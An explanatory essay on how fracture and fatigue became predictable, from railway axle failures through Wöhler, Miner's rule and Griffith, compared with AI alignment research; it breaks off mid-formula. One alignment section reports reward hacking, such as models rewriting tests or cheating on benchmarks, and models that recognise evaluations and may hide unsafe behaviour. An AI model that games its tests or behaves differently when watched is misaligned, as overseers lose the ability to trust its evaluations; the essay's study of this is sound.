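# How fracture and fatigue became predictable, and whether AI alignment research can follow

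## What it means to predict a failure

Fracture mechanics is the study of how cracks make structures break. According to Roylance's *Introduction to Fracture Mechanics* (2001), the engineer assumes that a crack is already present and looks for the relation between its length, the material's resistance to crack growth and the stress at which the crack suddenly spreads. People have split stone and wood on purpose since prehistory, but the field is recent. According to American Scientist's *Why Things Break* (2007), the railways brought growing cracks to engineers' attention because a broken axle or rail often killed people. Between 1837 and the 1970s, engineers went from collecting cases of unexplained breakage to calculating how large a crack a structure can bear and how fast the crack will grow.

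Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is at a much earlier stage. Researchers have collected a growing number of failures but have few ways to predict the next one by calculation. A few terms from each field will help in asking whether alignment research could follow the same path.

### One loaded bar

A one-tonne weight hanging from a steel bar one centimetre square pulls with a force of about 9,800 newtons. The bar's cross-section is 100 square millimetres, so each square millimetre carries about 98 newtons. Force per unit area is called stress, written σ. One newton per square millimetre is one megapascal (MPa), so the stress in the bar is about 98 MPa. Because stress accounts for the bar's cross-sectional area, a bar with twice the area and twice the weight is at the same stress and, to a first approximation, just as close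 to breaking.

Strength is the stress at which a material gives way. Engineers find it by testing prepared samples, as Akita University's *Introduction Into Design Engineering Week 12* explains. Steel usually starts to stretch permanently at one stress, its yield strength, and breaks at a higher one. Suppose a sample of this steel yields at 250 MPa. A sensible designer would keep the stress in the bar below that, because the weight may swing, the batch of steel may be poor, and the calculations may be wrong. Designers usually divide the yield strength by a number called the factor of safety and keep the working stress below the result, as Iowa State University's *What is a factor of safety?* explains. With a factor of 2.5, the limit is 100 MPa, and the bar is just within it.

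Filing a shallow groove across it hardly changes the average stress, but the force has to pass around the groove, so the stress at the groove's root rises well above the average. Engineers call any feature that raises the stress in this way a notch, whether it is a groove, a hole, a corner, a weld defect or a crack. Even fine scratches can reduce strength. *Fracture mechanics* (Erdogan, 2000) reports early experiments in which polishing the surface of machined specimens raised their strength by as much as 20 to 50 percent.

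The obvious repair, comparing the highest stress anywhere in the bar with the strength, is difficult to apply in practice, according to course notes on iMechanica that present it as the method students already know. One difficulty is that the elastic calculation gives an infinite stress at the tip of a perfectly sharp crack under any load. This would mean that every cracked bar has almost no strength, but real ones have some. A factor of safety does not solve the problem either. In an example by Roylance, an aluminium pressure vessel passes the ordinary check because its wall carries three quarters of its yield stress, yet a crack about a centimetre long would burst it.

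Bars also differ in how they break. A ductile bar stretches, then thins at one place before it breaks. Iowa State University counts a material as ductile if a sample lengthens by more than 5 percent before breaking. A brittle bar snaps with little prior deformation and, as Mueller notes in *Failure Analysis and Fracture*, few warning signs. Some ductile steels turn brittle below a certain temperature, which had serious consequences for the welded ships of the Second World War.

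Finally, loading and unloading the bar a million times may break it, even though no single load comes near its strength. This is fatigue, and Fatemi, in lecture notes from the University of Toledo, attributes at least half of all mechanical failures to it. Engineers measure it by loading samples repeatedly at various stress amplitudes (S), counting the cycles each one survives (N), and plotting the results as an S–N curve. For many steels the curve flattens out at a stress amplitude below which samples survive however long the test runs. According to course notes from MIT, engineers were designing with such curves well before anyone understood what repeated loading does inside the metal.

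### Forecasts that can be wrong

Engineers could design against fatigue without understanding it. A predictive theory, as this report uses the term, adds a rule for forecasting the failure of an untested structure from a quantity measured on a small specimen. The forecast must be specific enough for a test to prove it wrong.

Janssen, Zuidema and Wanhill (2024), in *Fracture Mechanics*, give a case with numbers. Laboratory tests on a certain steel yield a fracture toughness of 66 MPa√m, the odd unit coming from a stress multiplied by the square root of a length. For a wide plate with a crack right through it, the rule is that the crack runs when

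σ√(πa) = 66 MPa√m,

where a is half the crack's length in metres. At a stress of 138 MPa the plate can tolerate a crack of about 145 mm. At 310 MPa it can tolerate only about 28 mm, so a little more than doubling the stress cuts the permissible crack to a fifth. Anyone who doubts this can cut a 200 mm crack in such a plate, load it to 138 MPa and see whether it holds. If it does, something is wrong with the measurement or the theory.

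Engineers know roughly where the rule's limits are. Janssen and colleagues confine it to cases where the metal deforms permanently only in a small zone around the crack tip, and they require the toughness value to suit the thickness and temperature of the real part. Roylance warns that a specimen that is too thin gives an unrealistically high toughness.

A catalogue of cases, even a careful one, is far from enough to predict a failure. Roylance retells a story about a ship's cook who noticed a crack in the steel floor of the galley. His superiors told him not to worry, since the crack was tiny compared with the ship. The cook painted dates on the deck to mark how far the crack had grown after each bout of rough weather, and eventually the ship broke in two. His superiors were wrong to compare the crack with the ship, because the length at which a crack suddenly spreads depends on the stress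 and the material, not on the ship's size. The cook's dates were an excellent record of the crack's growth, but nobody could have worked out that length from them.

Explaining a failure afterwards is even easier, and often less useful. Erdogan writes that before the 1940s, people routinely blamed fractures on "material defects". This explanation is almost never false, because a close enough look will reveal a flaw in any broken part, but also in the parts still in service. To be useful, the explanation would have to specify which flaws are large enough to cause a fracture, and at what load.

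A fitted rule is harder to tell apart from a theory because it also gives numbers for cases outside the data. Bažant and Yavari (2005) give the example of pooling strength tests on reinforced-concrete beams made of different concretes. On logarithmic axes, the pooled results can appear to follow a straight line with a slope of −1/3, with strength falling as beams get larger. Extended to very large structures, that line overstates strength, with an error of about 80 percent. With a different range of beam sizes, the same procedure could have given any slope between 0 and −1/2. Bažant and Yavari recommend using a sound theory, checked against scaled beams of a single concrete.

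An S–N curve has some of the same weakness, because it is a good guide to parts like those tested but a poor one to a part of a new shape. Fitted rules are still useful, and the toughness rule itself contains a measured number. The two kinds of rule differ in whether there is a good reason to trust them beyond the data.

### Similitude and exposure

That reason usually takes the form of similitude: a specimen and a structure behave alike when some chosen quantity is equal in both. The wind tunnel is the familiar example. For the effects of air's stickiness, NASA's *Similarity Parameters* gives the quantity as the Reynolds number,

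Re = ρVL/μ,

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, L a length such as that of the wing, and μ the viscosity. If Re is close in the tunnel and in flight, the model reproduces these effects properly. If it is very different, the forces measured on the model are a bad guide to those on the aircraft.

So a one-tenth scale model, in the same air, needs ten times the speed. If the real aircraft flies at 60 metres per second, the model needs 600, which is nearly twice the speed of sound. At that speed the air compresses, which also changes the forces, so matching one quantity has created a mismatch in another. Most of the work in designing a model test is finding out which quantities must match and which can safely differ.

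Even a well-established choice can fail. *The Effect of the Laboratory Specimen on Fatigue Crack Growth Rate*, a study of cracked metal under repeated loads, describes similitude as the ability to relate laboratory data to structural response. It reports that under one common test method, the results from two standard kinds of specimen could not be made to agree.

Exposure, the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, is a simpler idea that people neglect more often. In 2025 jets had more accidents than turboprops but a lower accident rate, because they made far more flights. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 36 jet accidents in about 35 million flights and 15 turboprop accidents in fewer than 4 million. The rates were 1.03 accidents per million flights for jets and 4.08 for turboprops.

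An accident rate is only as reliable as its measure of exposure, such as flying hours. GAO's *General Aviation Safety* (2012), an audit for the US Congress, found that amateur-built aeroplanes accounted for 21 percent of the fatal accidents it compared but 4 percent of the flying hours. GAO declined to draw a confident conclusion about safety, however, because the hours came from a flawed survey of operators. Even with equal exposure, two groups may not be comparable. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that experience, equipment and flying conditions also affect risk.

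### Training a model, and what can go wrong

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn text into a guess at what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in pre-training developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

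The model then goes through post-training, much of which uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check. For most other tasks it comes from human preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would choose. Nobody writes out the rules by which the finished model behaves, so its developers have to test it to find out what it does.

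Alignment researchers try to ensure that training produces a system that does what its developers and users intend, and they call failure to do so misalignment. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, requires a system's objectives and behaviour to stay acceptably compatible with human values not only in ordinary use but also in the worst case, under deliberate attack and in conditions unlike those of training. Researchers change how they train models, devise tests to provoke bad behaviour, and study the network's internal workings.

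A recurring fault in AI models is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training or test measure without doing the intended task. For example, a programming model scored on whether its code passes a set of tests may rewrite the tests. A similar problem can arise in a call centre where staff are paid by the number of calls they finish in an hour. The manager wants callers helped, but employees can earn more by hanging up on anyone with a difficult problem.

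*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true value of an output minus its score. Reward hacking occurs when training moves a model towards outputs that score highly but are worth less. Early in training, score and quality tend to rise together. Harder optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs that are poorly covered by the examples the scoring is based on, and the score stops being a good guide to their quality.

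The term covers several faults. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes exploiting a learned scoring model, exploiting visible test cases, tampering with the computing environment and skimping on qualities that nobody measures, and advises against pooling them into one rate. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 percent. Both figures come from only one family of models under one test protocol.

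### Whether the comparison is fair

The question is which of the conditions that let engineers predict fracture exist in alignment research as of December 2026, which are missing, and which people could create on purpose.

It is reasonable to ask whether alignment research can make AI failures predictable, as the study of fracture did for cracks. Erdogan observes that the designers of structures that suffered major brittle fractures in the 1940s and 1950s appear to have followed the existing rules in full. AI developers are in a similar position when a model passes its tests and then misbehaves. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that people sometimes describe alignment research as lacking established theories, methods and concepts, and much the same was true of the study of cracks in 1900. AI researchers have one advantage, which is that they can copy a model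 exactly and run it thousands of times, whereas no two steel plates are quite identical.

Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie treats this target only as a motivating analogy, because alignment has no actuarial base rates or well-defined failure modes, and its systems keep changing. He adds that the possible inputs to a capable model are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish the denominator of a failure rate, and that nobody can ethically test a system to failure when the failure might be a catastrophe for civilisation.

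Some of these objections are weaker than others. Engineers' materials also kept changing. Welded hulls and, later, high-strength alloys fractured in ways that earlier experience had not prepared anyone for, yet researchers still developed a theory of fracture. Change therefore does not rule out a theory, though the theory may fall behind.

The possibility of concealment seems more serious. Navaie points out that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, in which case a pass could itself be a sign of the problem. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can already tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response. Steel presents no parallel problem. A specimen that is too thin or too warm can give a misleading result, but an engineer can measure thickness and temperature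 and allow for them. It is much less clear what a researcher should measure to allow for a model recognising the test.

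## Broken axles and the first fatigue rules, 1837–1945

The earliest known fatigue tests came from the mines around Clausthal in northern Germany, where conveyor chains had been breaking in service. In 1837 Albert, a mining official, published results from a machine he had built to test them. Schütz (1996) notes in *A History of Fatigue* that Albert tested the actual chains, whereas many later researchers tested only samples of the material. The only substitute for chain was hemp rope, an expensive import, so Albert invented the wire rope. Replacing the chains was sensible for a mine, but it did not show how long a chain would last, and wire ropes eventually failed under repeated loading too.

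The railways brought the problem to public attention. On 8 May 1842 an axle snapped on the first of two locomotives pulling a crowded train from Versailles to Paris. Both engines derailed, and five cars piled up on top of them and caught fire with their doors locked from the outside. Schütz mistakenly dates the accident to 5 October; *Mass Death and Funerary Transition* (Carol, 2023) draws on newspaper reports from that May. Schütz also puts the dead at 60, but the true number is uncertain. A trial a few weeks later settled on 55 deaths, but newspaper estimates had run from about 40 to more than 150, and people feared that the fire had consumed some bodies completely.

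Axles were a likely place for fatigue to appear. Hillmansen and Smith, in *Assessing Fatigue Crack Growth in Railway Axles*, explain that the weight of the vehicle bends the axle slightly, so each point on its surface alternates between compression and equal tension as the axle turns. A wheel one metre across turns about 320 times in a kilometre, so after 100,000 km its axle has been through some 30 million reversals of stress, far more than most earlier machinery underwent.

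Bridges broke too. In 1847 a span of the railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester collapsed under a train, killing five people. Each of its girders was almost 100 feet long and consisted of three cast-iron beams clamped end to end by wrought-iron rods. Engineers had built bridges of this type since about 1830, and because the early ones held up, they made later ones longer and with smaller factors of safety. According to American Scientist, the designer, Robert Stephenson, insisted that the train had derailed and struck the girder sideways, but eyewitnesses contradicted him. The inquest jury decided that the girder was too weak for fast trains, and feared that a hundred or so similar bridges were also unsafe. Later investigators have blamed the five inches of ballast that the railway added to the deck just before the collapse, twisting of the girder, and most recently fatigue cracks that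 started at the sharp corners of a decorative moulding. Parts of the girder were lost in the river, so nobody is likely to establish the cause.

Seven years later, Braithwaite's *On the Fatigue and consequent Fracture of Metals* collected several breakages that engineers had called unaccountable. At a London brewery, a vat had stood for years on cast-iron girders before they broke and killed a man. Braithwaite thought that filling and emptying the vat had bent the girders back and forth until they broke. At another brewery, the solder in a long run of copper cooling pipes was crumbling, and people blamed chemicals in the water. Braithwaite found that the solder was still perfect at joints in the same water that had stiff metal flanges. He concluded that the pulsing of the pump was flexing the other joints and breaking up their solder. Iron collars around those joints stopped the leaks.

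Braithwaite's best case was a set of pumps with cast-iron cranks. When the water in the well fell, the brewery lowered the pumps by 20 feet, which raised the pressure on the pistons by about an eighth, and a crank broke. The brewery then raised the reservoir, and the crank broke again. It lowered the pumps once more, and a third fracture followed. A stronger set of cranks then ran day and night for more than twelve years. Each fracture had followed an increase in load, so the sequence was much like an experiment. Even so, Braithwaite could conclude only that the cranks had been too weak. He could not work out how much stronger they needed to be, or how long the old ones would have lasted at the original pressure.

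Braithwaite credited the word "fatigue" to a colleague, Joshua Field, though the French engineer Poncelet had already used it of springs in 1839. Schütz mentions an engineer who by 1854 had seen a collection of hundreds, if not thousands, of broken railway axles. Nobody could calculate a failure rate from such a collection without also knowing how many axles were still running and how far each had travelled. The operators of French mail coaches were in some ways ahead of the railways. Some replaced their axles after 60,000 km, and others inspected them after 70,000 km and welded up any cracks, which they found mostly where the axle changed thickness.

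### Crystallised iron

Engineers disagreed about what repeated loading did to the metal. Wrought iron often tears with a fibrous surface, like wood, but many parts that broke in service had grainy, crystalline surfaces. The most popular explanation, which James (2014) attributes to Hood, was that repeated loading gradually turned the fibres into crystals, and the iron then snapped under a shock it would once have survived.

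In an 1843 paper, *On the causes of the unexpected breakage of the Journals of Railway Axles*, Rankine objected that nobody who finds crystals in a broken axle can show that they were absent when it was new. As evidence against the theory, he described five axles whose iron was still fibrous, chosen from a large collection that had broken after two to four years. Each had broken at the corner where the journal, the narrower end that turns in the bearing, met the thicker body of the axle. A smooth crack, on average half an inch deep, ran all the way round the neck and appeared to have crept inwards until the sound iron left in the middle was too thin to bear the shocks.

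Rankine proposed forging the axle with a large curve at the shoulder instead of an abrupt step. He had several axles made with the curve at one end and the usual corner at the other, and had them broken with a hammer. The ends with corners broke at the first blow, while the curved ends took between five and eight. The test did not settle the dispute, because a new axle under a hammer has had no time either to crystallise or to crack slowly. It showed only that a curved shoulder resists blows better. Rankine's advice has lasted better than his explanation, which was that the stretching of the iron's fibres stops suddenly at the shoulder.

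Kirkaldy tested this more directly, in experiments that Fidler summarises in *Appearance Of The Fractured Surface Of Wrought Iron*. He found that wrought iron always looked crystalline if it broke suddenly and fibrous if it broke gradually. With some kinds of iron, he could make pieces cut from the same bar look quite different by changing their shape or the way he loaded them. The crystals were therefore poor evidence that the iron had changed in service. If a crack grows slowly through most of an axle and the rest snaps, the part that snapped should look crystalline whatever the iron was like before.

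The crystallisation theory survived anyway. The royal commission that followed the Dee collapse reported in 1849 that its broken beams showed a "peculiar crystalline fracture", and Braithwaite believed that fatigue altered the structure of the metal at the break. In 1864 Fairbairn, in *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes of Load*, still called crystallisation "not improbable", while admitting that its causes were unknown. The idea may have lasted because it could explain any sudden break after the event, and nobody had used it to predict how many loadings a part would survive, which an experiment could have contradicted.

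Microscope work finally discredited the theory that repeated loading changed metal from fibre to crystal. In 1903 the British researchers Ewing and Humfrey examined the surface of test pieces that they had bent repeatedly by rotating them under load. They saw slip bands, fine lines where layers within a metal grain have slid past one another. Metals consist of crystals from the start, and cracks can begin along these bands without any change in structure from fibre to crystal. James considers the older theory completely discredited by that date. But Gadd, in *Fatigue from the Metallurgist's Viewpoint*, later reported that some investigators thought the simple slip theories of 1899 to 1933 were only partly true. Engineers had begun to measure how many repeated loads a part could withstand before there was an agreed mechanism.

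### Counting loads to failure

Fairbairn describes earlier experiments by the royal commission on iron in railway structures, in which steam-driven cams pressed bars down and let them spring back thousands of times. The experimenters set each push to bend the bar as far as a given fraction of its breaking weight would.

Three cast-iron bars failed after 490, 617 and 900 bends when a cam repeatedly bent them to half the breaking weight and released them suddenly. At one third of the breaking weight, three bars survived 10,000 bends with no apparent loss of strength and another survived 100,000, but one broke after 51,538. A second cam shook the bars as it bent them. At half the breaking weight, one bar on this cam broke after 28,602 bends and another was unharmed after 30,000, more than thirty times the life of the bars on the first cam. The size of the deflection therefore did not determine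 the life by itself, and far too few bars were tested to work out what else did. The broad finding that iron would scarcely bear repeated loads of a third of its breaking weight was still a useful warning.

Fairbairn then tested a riveted wrought-iron girder with a 20-foot span at the request of the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railway safety. A water-wheel lowered a weight onto the girder and lifted it off again, day and night. At a quarter of its breaking weight, the girder showed no visible change after 1,000,000 loadings. Fairbairn raised the load to two fifths, and the girder broke after 5,175 more loadings. According to Fairbairn, the bridge engineer Brunel had been prepared to use working loads of one third to two fifths of the breaking weight.

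The official stress limit for wrought-iron railway bridges was 5 tons per square inch, or about 77 MPa. Fairbairn could find no principle behind it, and when he asked the Board of Trade, it only restated the requirement. He also complained that the limit did not distinguish between tension and compression, and left it unclear how to count the bridge's own weight. The limit may well have been reasonable, but an engineer with an unusual bridge could not tell whether it still applied.

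### Wöhler's axles

August Wöhler, who was in charge of the machinery of a Prussian railway between Berlin and Breslau, began by measuring the loads on axles. In the late 1850s he built a gauge whose levers scratched the bending of an axle onto a zinc plate. He fitted it to freight and passenger cars and recorded the largest deflection on each trip, over 22,000 km in all. To work out the forces from the scratches, he applied a known force at the rims of the wheels and noted how far the axle bent.

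The largest forces on the road were 1.33 times the force from the weight of the standing car, and Wöhler used them to calculate the stresses in the axle. He expected the bearings to wear out the axle's journals after about 200,000 miles, and he judged that the largest stresses came less than once a mile. An axle that could withstand 200,000 of them would therefore last long enough. He had no fatigue tests yet, so he estimated the load that would meet this condition at about 6,800 kg per axle.

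From 1860 Wöhler published the results of his fatigue tests. His first machine rotated an axle under a bending load, as in service, but ran very slowly. He designed others to bend, pull and twist plain and notched specimens. His steels had a fatigue limit, a stress below which specimens did not break. According to James, this limit appeared at lives beyond about 500,000 cycles.

His final report, in 1870, contained what engineers came to call Wöhler's laws. A stress repeated many times can break a material even if it is below the material's static strength, the stress that would break it in a single slow pull. The number of cycles a material survives depends mainly on the stress amplitude, which is half the difference between the highest and lowest stress in each cycle. The highest stress has a smaller effect, but as it rises, the amplitude the material can bear gets smaller.

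Wöhler's figures for machine parts show how the two effects combine. He wrote that a connecting rod, which the engine alternately pulls and pushes, must be stronger by a factor of 9 to 5 than a bridge member that is only ever pulled. At the same peak stress, the rod has twice the stress amplitude because its stress swings equally far in the other direction. If only amplitude mattered, the factor would be 2. It is 1.8 because the steady pull on the bridge member also does some harm. By the same reasoning, the springs of a railway car can safely carry very high stresses because these vary only a little.

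Wöhler drew from this a design rule with two safety factors. The highest stress in service should be no more than half the static strength, and the stress amplitude no more than half of what the material could bear indefinitely. A designer who used only the ordinary factor of safety could easily satisfy the first condition and still build an axle that would break. Wöhler allowed higher stresses in parts that did not need to last for ever. For example, if the worst stresses on an axle came from crossing switches in the track, and the designer knew how many switches it would cross, the axle only had to survive many millions of those stresses.

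In another paper of 1870, Wöhler recalled that people had blamed crystallisation, the earth's magnetism and "other dark notions" before they accepted that the axles were too weak. Once they did, he wrote, they soon identified the loads responsible. That makes it sound easier than it was, as he had spent more than a decade on the subject. But the order of his work does seem to have mattered. Other experimenters had picked convenient fractions of the breaking weight, whereas Wöhler knew which stresses an axle would meet and could compare them directly with the ones that broke his specimens.

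In his 1888 textbook *The Testing of Materials of Construction*, Unwin used Wöhler's results to explain the stresses that engineers already allowed. The Conway Bridge in Wales, where trains added little to its own great weight, carried 7 tons per square inch. Ordinary iron bridges carried at most 5, axles about 4, and machine parts that were alternately pulled and pushed sometimes only 2, a twelfth of the static strength. People commonly described the gap between these stresses and the static strength as an allowance for contingencies. Unwin found it incredible that anyone should need an allowance of 1,100 percent, and noted that the margin was not obviously largest where overloading was most likely. He thought it much more probable that the elastic limit, beyond which a material no longer springs back fully, sets the safe working stress, and that this limit changes with the range over which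 the stress varies.

### Laboratories and a shortage of data

Wöhler's rules were of little use to a railway that did not know what steel it was buying. In 1876 he proposed to the technical committee of the German railways that iron and steel should meet official minimum strengths, with tests carried out by official laboratories. German and Austrian steelmakers protested violently in 1881, according to Schütz, but failed to stop him. They probably objected because a published minimum gives customers grounds to send a delivery back. The proposal led to the Royal Prussian testing laboratories in Berlin, which still exist as Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing.

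By 1888 governments supported laboratories in Berlin, Munich and Vienna, and a newer one at Watertown in the United States. Unwin, who worked in London, thought Britain had produced no comparably complete investigations and doubted it would follow the example. He distinguished commercial tests, which compare samples with a more or less arbitrary standard, from scientific ones, which measure properties that a designer can use in a calculation. He also suggested that only public institutions under eminent directors could publish their methods and results in full.

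Wöhler had published his own results as tables. His successor in Berlin, Spangenberg, plotted them as curves, the ancestors of the modern S–N curve. In 1910 the American engineer Basquin drew the sloping part of such curves with logarithmic scales on both axes, and found that they were close to straight lines. This means that stress amplitude and life follow a power law,

σₐ = C·Nⁿ,

where σₐ is the stress amplitude, N the number of cycles to failure, and C and n constants for the material, with n negative. If n is −0.1, for example, halving the amplitude multiplies the life by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. Conversely, an error of only 7 percent in the stress changes the predicted life by a factor of about two, which is one reason why fatigue lives are so hard to predict closely.

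Basquin gave a large table of values for C and n, most of them from Wöhler's tests, which were by then 50 to 60 years old. Several people had run fatigue tests in the meantime, including Spangenberg, Bauschinger in Munich and Baker in Britain, but they had evidently not added much data. The tests were slow. Fairbairn's machine made seven or eight strokes a minute, so a million loadings took at least three months and gave one result for one girder. A whole curve needs many specimens, and each material needs its own curve. Basquin was lucky that Wöhler had recorded so much, in a form that others could still use.

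Basquin's formula summarized measurements, and nobody had derived it from what happens inside the metal. The constants for one steel did not help predict the life of another. The line also had to stop at the fatigue limit, where the curve flattened out, and the formula did not show where that was. *Constant life diagrams* (Sendeckyj, 2001) describes a similar history for the charts that show which combinations of steady and varying stress give the same life. One of the two early approaches was to fit curves to Wöhler's results.

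### Adding up unequal loads

An S–N curve comes from specimens that each bear the same load over and over, but an axle crosses switches, takes bends and runs over smooth track, all on one trip. Wöhler had dealt with this by counting only the largest stresses. In 1924 Palmgren, a Swede working on ball bearings, proposed a way of counting all of them. If a part would last N cycles at a certain stress, then n cycles at that stress use up a fraction n/N of its life. The part fails when the fractions for all the stress levels add up to one:

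n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + … = 1.

Suppose a machine part goes through a repeating block of loads. The block contains 100,000 cycles at a level where the part would last 1,000,000, then 20,000 at a level where it would last 100,000, and 3,000 at a level where it would last only 10,000. The fractions of life used are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so the part should survive 1/0.6, or about 1.7, blocks. The 3,000 heaviest cycles are less than 3 percent of the total but do half the damage, so counting the rare heavy loads correctly is especially important.

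The rule is simple because it assumes that every cycle at a given stress does equal damage and that the order of the loads makes no difference. These assumptions are doubtful if a few heavy loads can start a crack that lighter loads then lengthen. Langer, an American, arrived at the same rule in 1937, probably without knowing of Palmgren's paper. He suggested splitting the life into the time before a crack forms and the time it spends growing, with a separate sum for each.

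Miner, another American, published the rule again in 1945 and was the first to check it by experiment, though Schütz thinks his tests were unsuitable. Miner also listed restrictions on its use. According to Schütz, they would have made the rule impossible to apply in practice if later users, including Miner, had followed them. From about 1950 other researchers reported failures at sums anywhere from 0.1 to 10. At a sum of 0.1, the part in the example would break at the end of the 100,000 light cycles that open the first block. At 10, it would last almost 17 blocks. Schütz dismisses these tests as well, because most of them added a few overloads to an otherwise constant load, unlike the loads parts meet in service. Machines that could reproduce realistic loads quickly appeared only towards the end of the 1950s. For more than thirty years, then, engineers used the rule for lack of a better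 one, although nobody had been able to test it properly.

In Germany, Ernst Gassner avoided the sum by testing parts under the mixture of loads itself. The German aviation research institute, the DVL, had begun studying aircraft fatigue after a Dornier airliner lost a wing in 1927, killing all six people aboard. From 1932 its staff measured loads in flight. One study covered six types of aircraft over about 700 hours, and another recorded strains in the wing spars of two Lufthansa types over about 60 hours. Gassner used such records to work out how often a wing met loads of each size. In tests he described from 1939 onwards, he applied small and large loads in steps, in roughly the proportions met in service, and repeated the sequence until the part failed. He then plotted the largest load in the mixture against the total number of cycles to failure.

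This was in effect a return to Wöhler's approach of taking measurements in service first and then designing tests to match. Aircraft makers quickly adopted it, and Junkers ran 57 such tests on different designs of a single joint in the wing spar of one bomber. Schütz, who admits that his history may favour German work, ranks Gassner with Wöhler as an engineer who drew practical conclusions from his tests. For example, Gassner considered a new aluminium alloy that was stronger than the standard one in a single pull but no better in fatigue. He reasoned that a designer would pay for the new alloy only to use higher stresses, which would shorten the life of the part.

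### Two dead ends

Some of the test data led to no useful result. One idea, associated with the American Kommers, was that running a part for a while just below its fatigue limit would strengthen it. Experimenters loaded specimens gently, then raised the stress, and found that some survived more than an ordinary specimen should. Engineers called this understressing, or coaxing, and one German paper recommended running in a new car engine carefully to strengthen the crankshaft. The subject was still prominent in a thesis by Goodwin (1947).

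Schütz's explanation is that fatigue limits vary widely between specimens, and some of the gently loaded ones had been strong to begin with. Statistical tests after the war, with enough specimens to measure this variation, showed no sign of coaxing, and Schütz concludes that it never existed. The mistake is odd because Kommers and his colleague Moore had been the first to write explicitly about scatter in fatigue results, in 1927. Palmgren had already allowed for scatter in 1924 by designing for the life that nine bearings in ten would exceed.

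The other dead end was French's "damage line", a boundary on the S–N diagram meant to separate harmless periods of overload from harmful ones. Even Gassner believed in it for a time. Müller-Stock, who ran almost 300 fatigue tests in Germany in the 1930s and analysed them statistically, showed that there was no single line. Even a few cycles above the fatigue limit do some damage. In both episodes, researchers inferred a law from a difference that they had not checked by repeating the test on more specimens, because each test took so long.

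### New shapes and existing cracks

Wöhler restricted his safety factors to plain sections, and wrote that riveted joints, keyed joints and other shapes needed their own tests. Later researchers tried to remove this restriction by calculation. In 1898 Kirsch showed that a round hole in a very wide plate triples the stress at its edge, which would cut the fatigue strength to a third if strength fell in proportion. In 1924 Gough compared fatigue tests with Coker's optical measurements of the stress at V-shaped notches, and concluded that a notch reduces fatigue strength less than the increase in stress would suggest.

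Thum, a professor at Darmstadt who held that the shape of a component mattered more than its material, therefore used a separate factor for fatigue, which was the strength of a plain specimen divided by that of a notched one. He called it a "crutch" for limping from one to the other. The factor changed with the material, the notch and the type of loading, so an engineer with a new shape had to find it by running the fatigue tests it was meant to replace. Thum advised engineers to test the component itself. This works, and Schütz thinks it is still the only sure method, but the designer has to build the part before learning how long it will last.

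The rules were even less useful once a part had cracked. An S–N curve gives the number of cycles needed to break a new specimen, but not when a crack appeared or how long it was at any point before the break. Two axles with the same loading history have the same damage sum, even if one is sound and the other is cracked halfway through. Wöhler had several times seen barely visible cracks in cast-steel axles grow 20 mm or more into the metal over some years of service. All he could do was replace the axle. To decide whether it could safely have run for another month, he would have needed to know how fast such a crack grows under a given stress and at what depth the axle breaks. Langer pointed out in 1937 that his version of the damage sum needed separate curves for crack growth, but the first tests of that kind had been run only the year before. Griffith had published a theory of fracture in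 cracked glass in 1920, but fatigue researchers were still trying to describe crack growth without it in the 1950s.

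## Griffith's theory of cracks, 1907–1945

Ordinary solids break at much lower stresses than the forces between their molecules would suggest. The heat needed to vaporise a metal gives a rough estimate of how strongly its molecules attract one another, and so of the stress needed to pull them apart. Griffith (1920), in *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids*, quoted such estimates for eight metals, including about 32,000 MPa for iron. In ordinary tests, metals broke at a twentieth to a hundredth of the estimated stresses.

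Strength also depended on size, which is odd if strength is a property of the material. Leonardo da Vinci hung weights from iron wires and found that a wire half as long could carry more. In 1858 Karmarsch fitted the strength of metal wires with the formula A + B/d, where d is the diameter and A and B are constants, so thinner wires withstood higher stresses. The modern explanation of Leonardo's result is that a long wire is more likely than a short one to contain a bad flaw (Selinger, 1995, *Catastrophic Failures Propagate Field of Fracture Mechanics*). But nobody in 1900 could calculate how much a flaw of a given size would weaken a wire.

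### Infinite stress at the crack tip

In 1907 the German researcher Wieghardt calculated the stresses in an elastic wedge with a force on one of its faces, and treated a crack as a special case. Near the tip of a crack, the stress is proportional to 1/√r, where r is the distance from the tip. It doubles each time the distance falls to a quarter, so the calculated stress at the tip is infinite. Wieghardt accepted the usual view that a material breaks where the stress reaches its strength. This left him with a paradox, because the view implies that any load would break a cracked body, yet cracked bodies can carry loads.

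Wieghardt proposed that a material breaks "over a small section", as Erdogan quotes him in translation, rather than at a single point. The average stress over a short distance from the tip is finite. For a 1/√r stress, it is twice the stress at the far end of that distance. But the average depends on the distance chosen, which elastic theory does not specify. Wieghardt did not resolve this and went on to consider the direction in which the crack would run. According to Cotterell (2002), in *The past, present, and future of fracture mechanics*, he narrowly missed the idea of a critical stress intensity, on which engineers later built the subject.

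Few people noticed Wieghardt's work, and the journal that published it closed in 1922. *Fracture mechanics and materials testing* (1999) traces the work to a practical case of failure and says it was especially neglected in the English-speaking world.

### Scratches that did too little harm

In 1913 Inglis, a British professor, solved the problem of an elliptical hole in a stretched plate. If the hole is 2a long and 2b wide, and lies across the direction of the pull, the stress at its ends is

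σ_tip = σ(1 + 2a/b),

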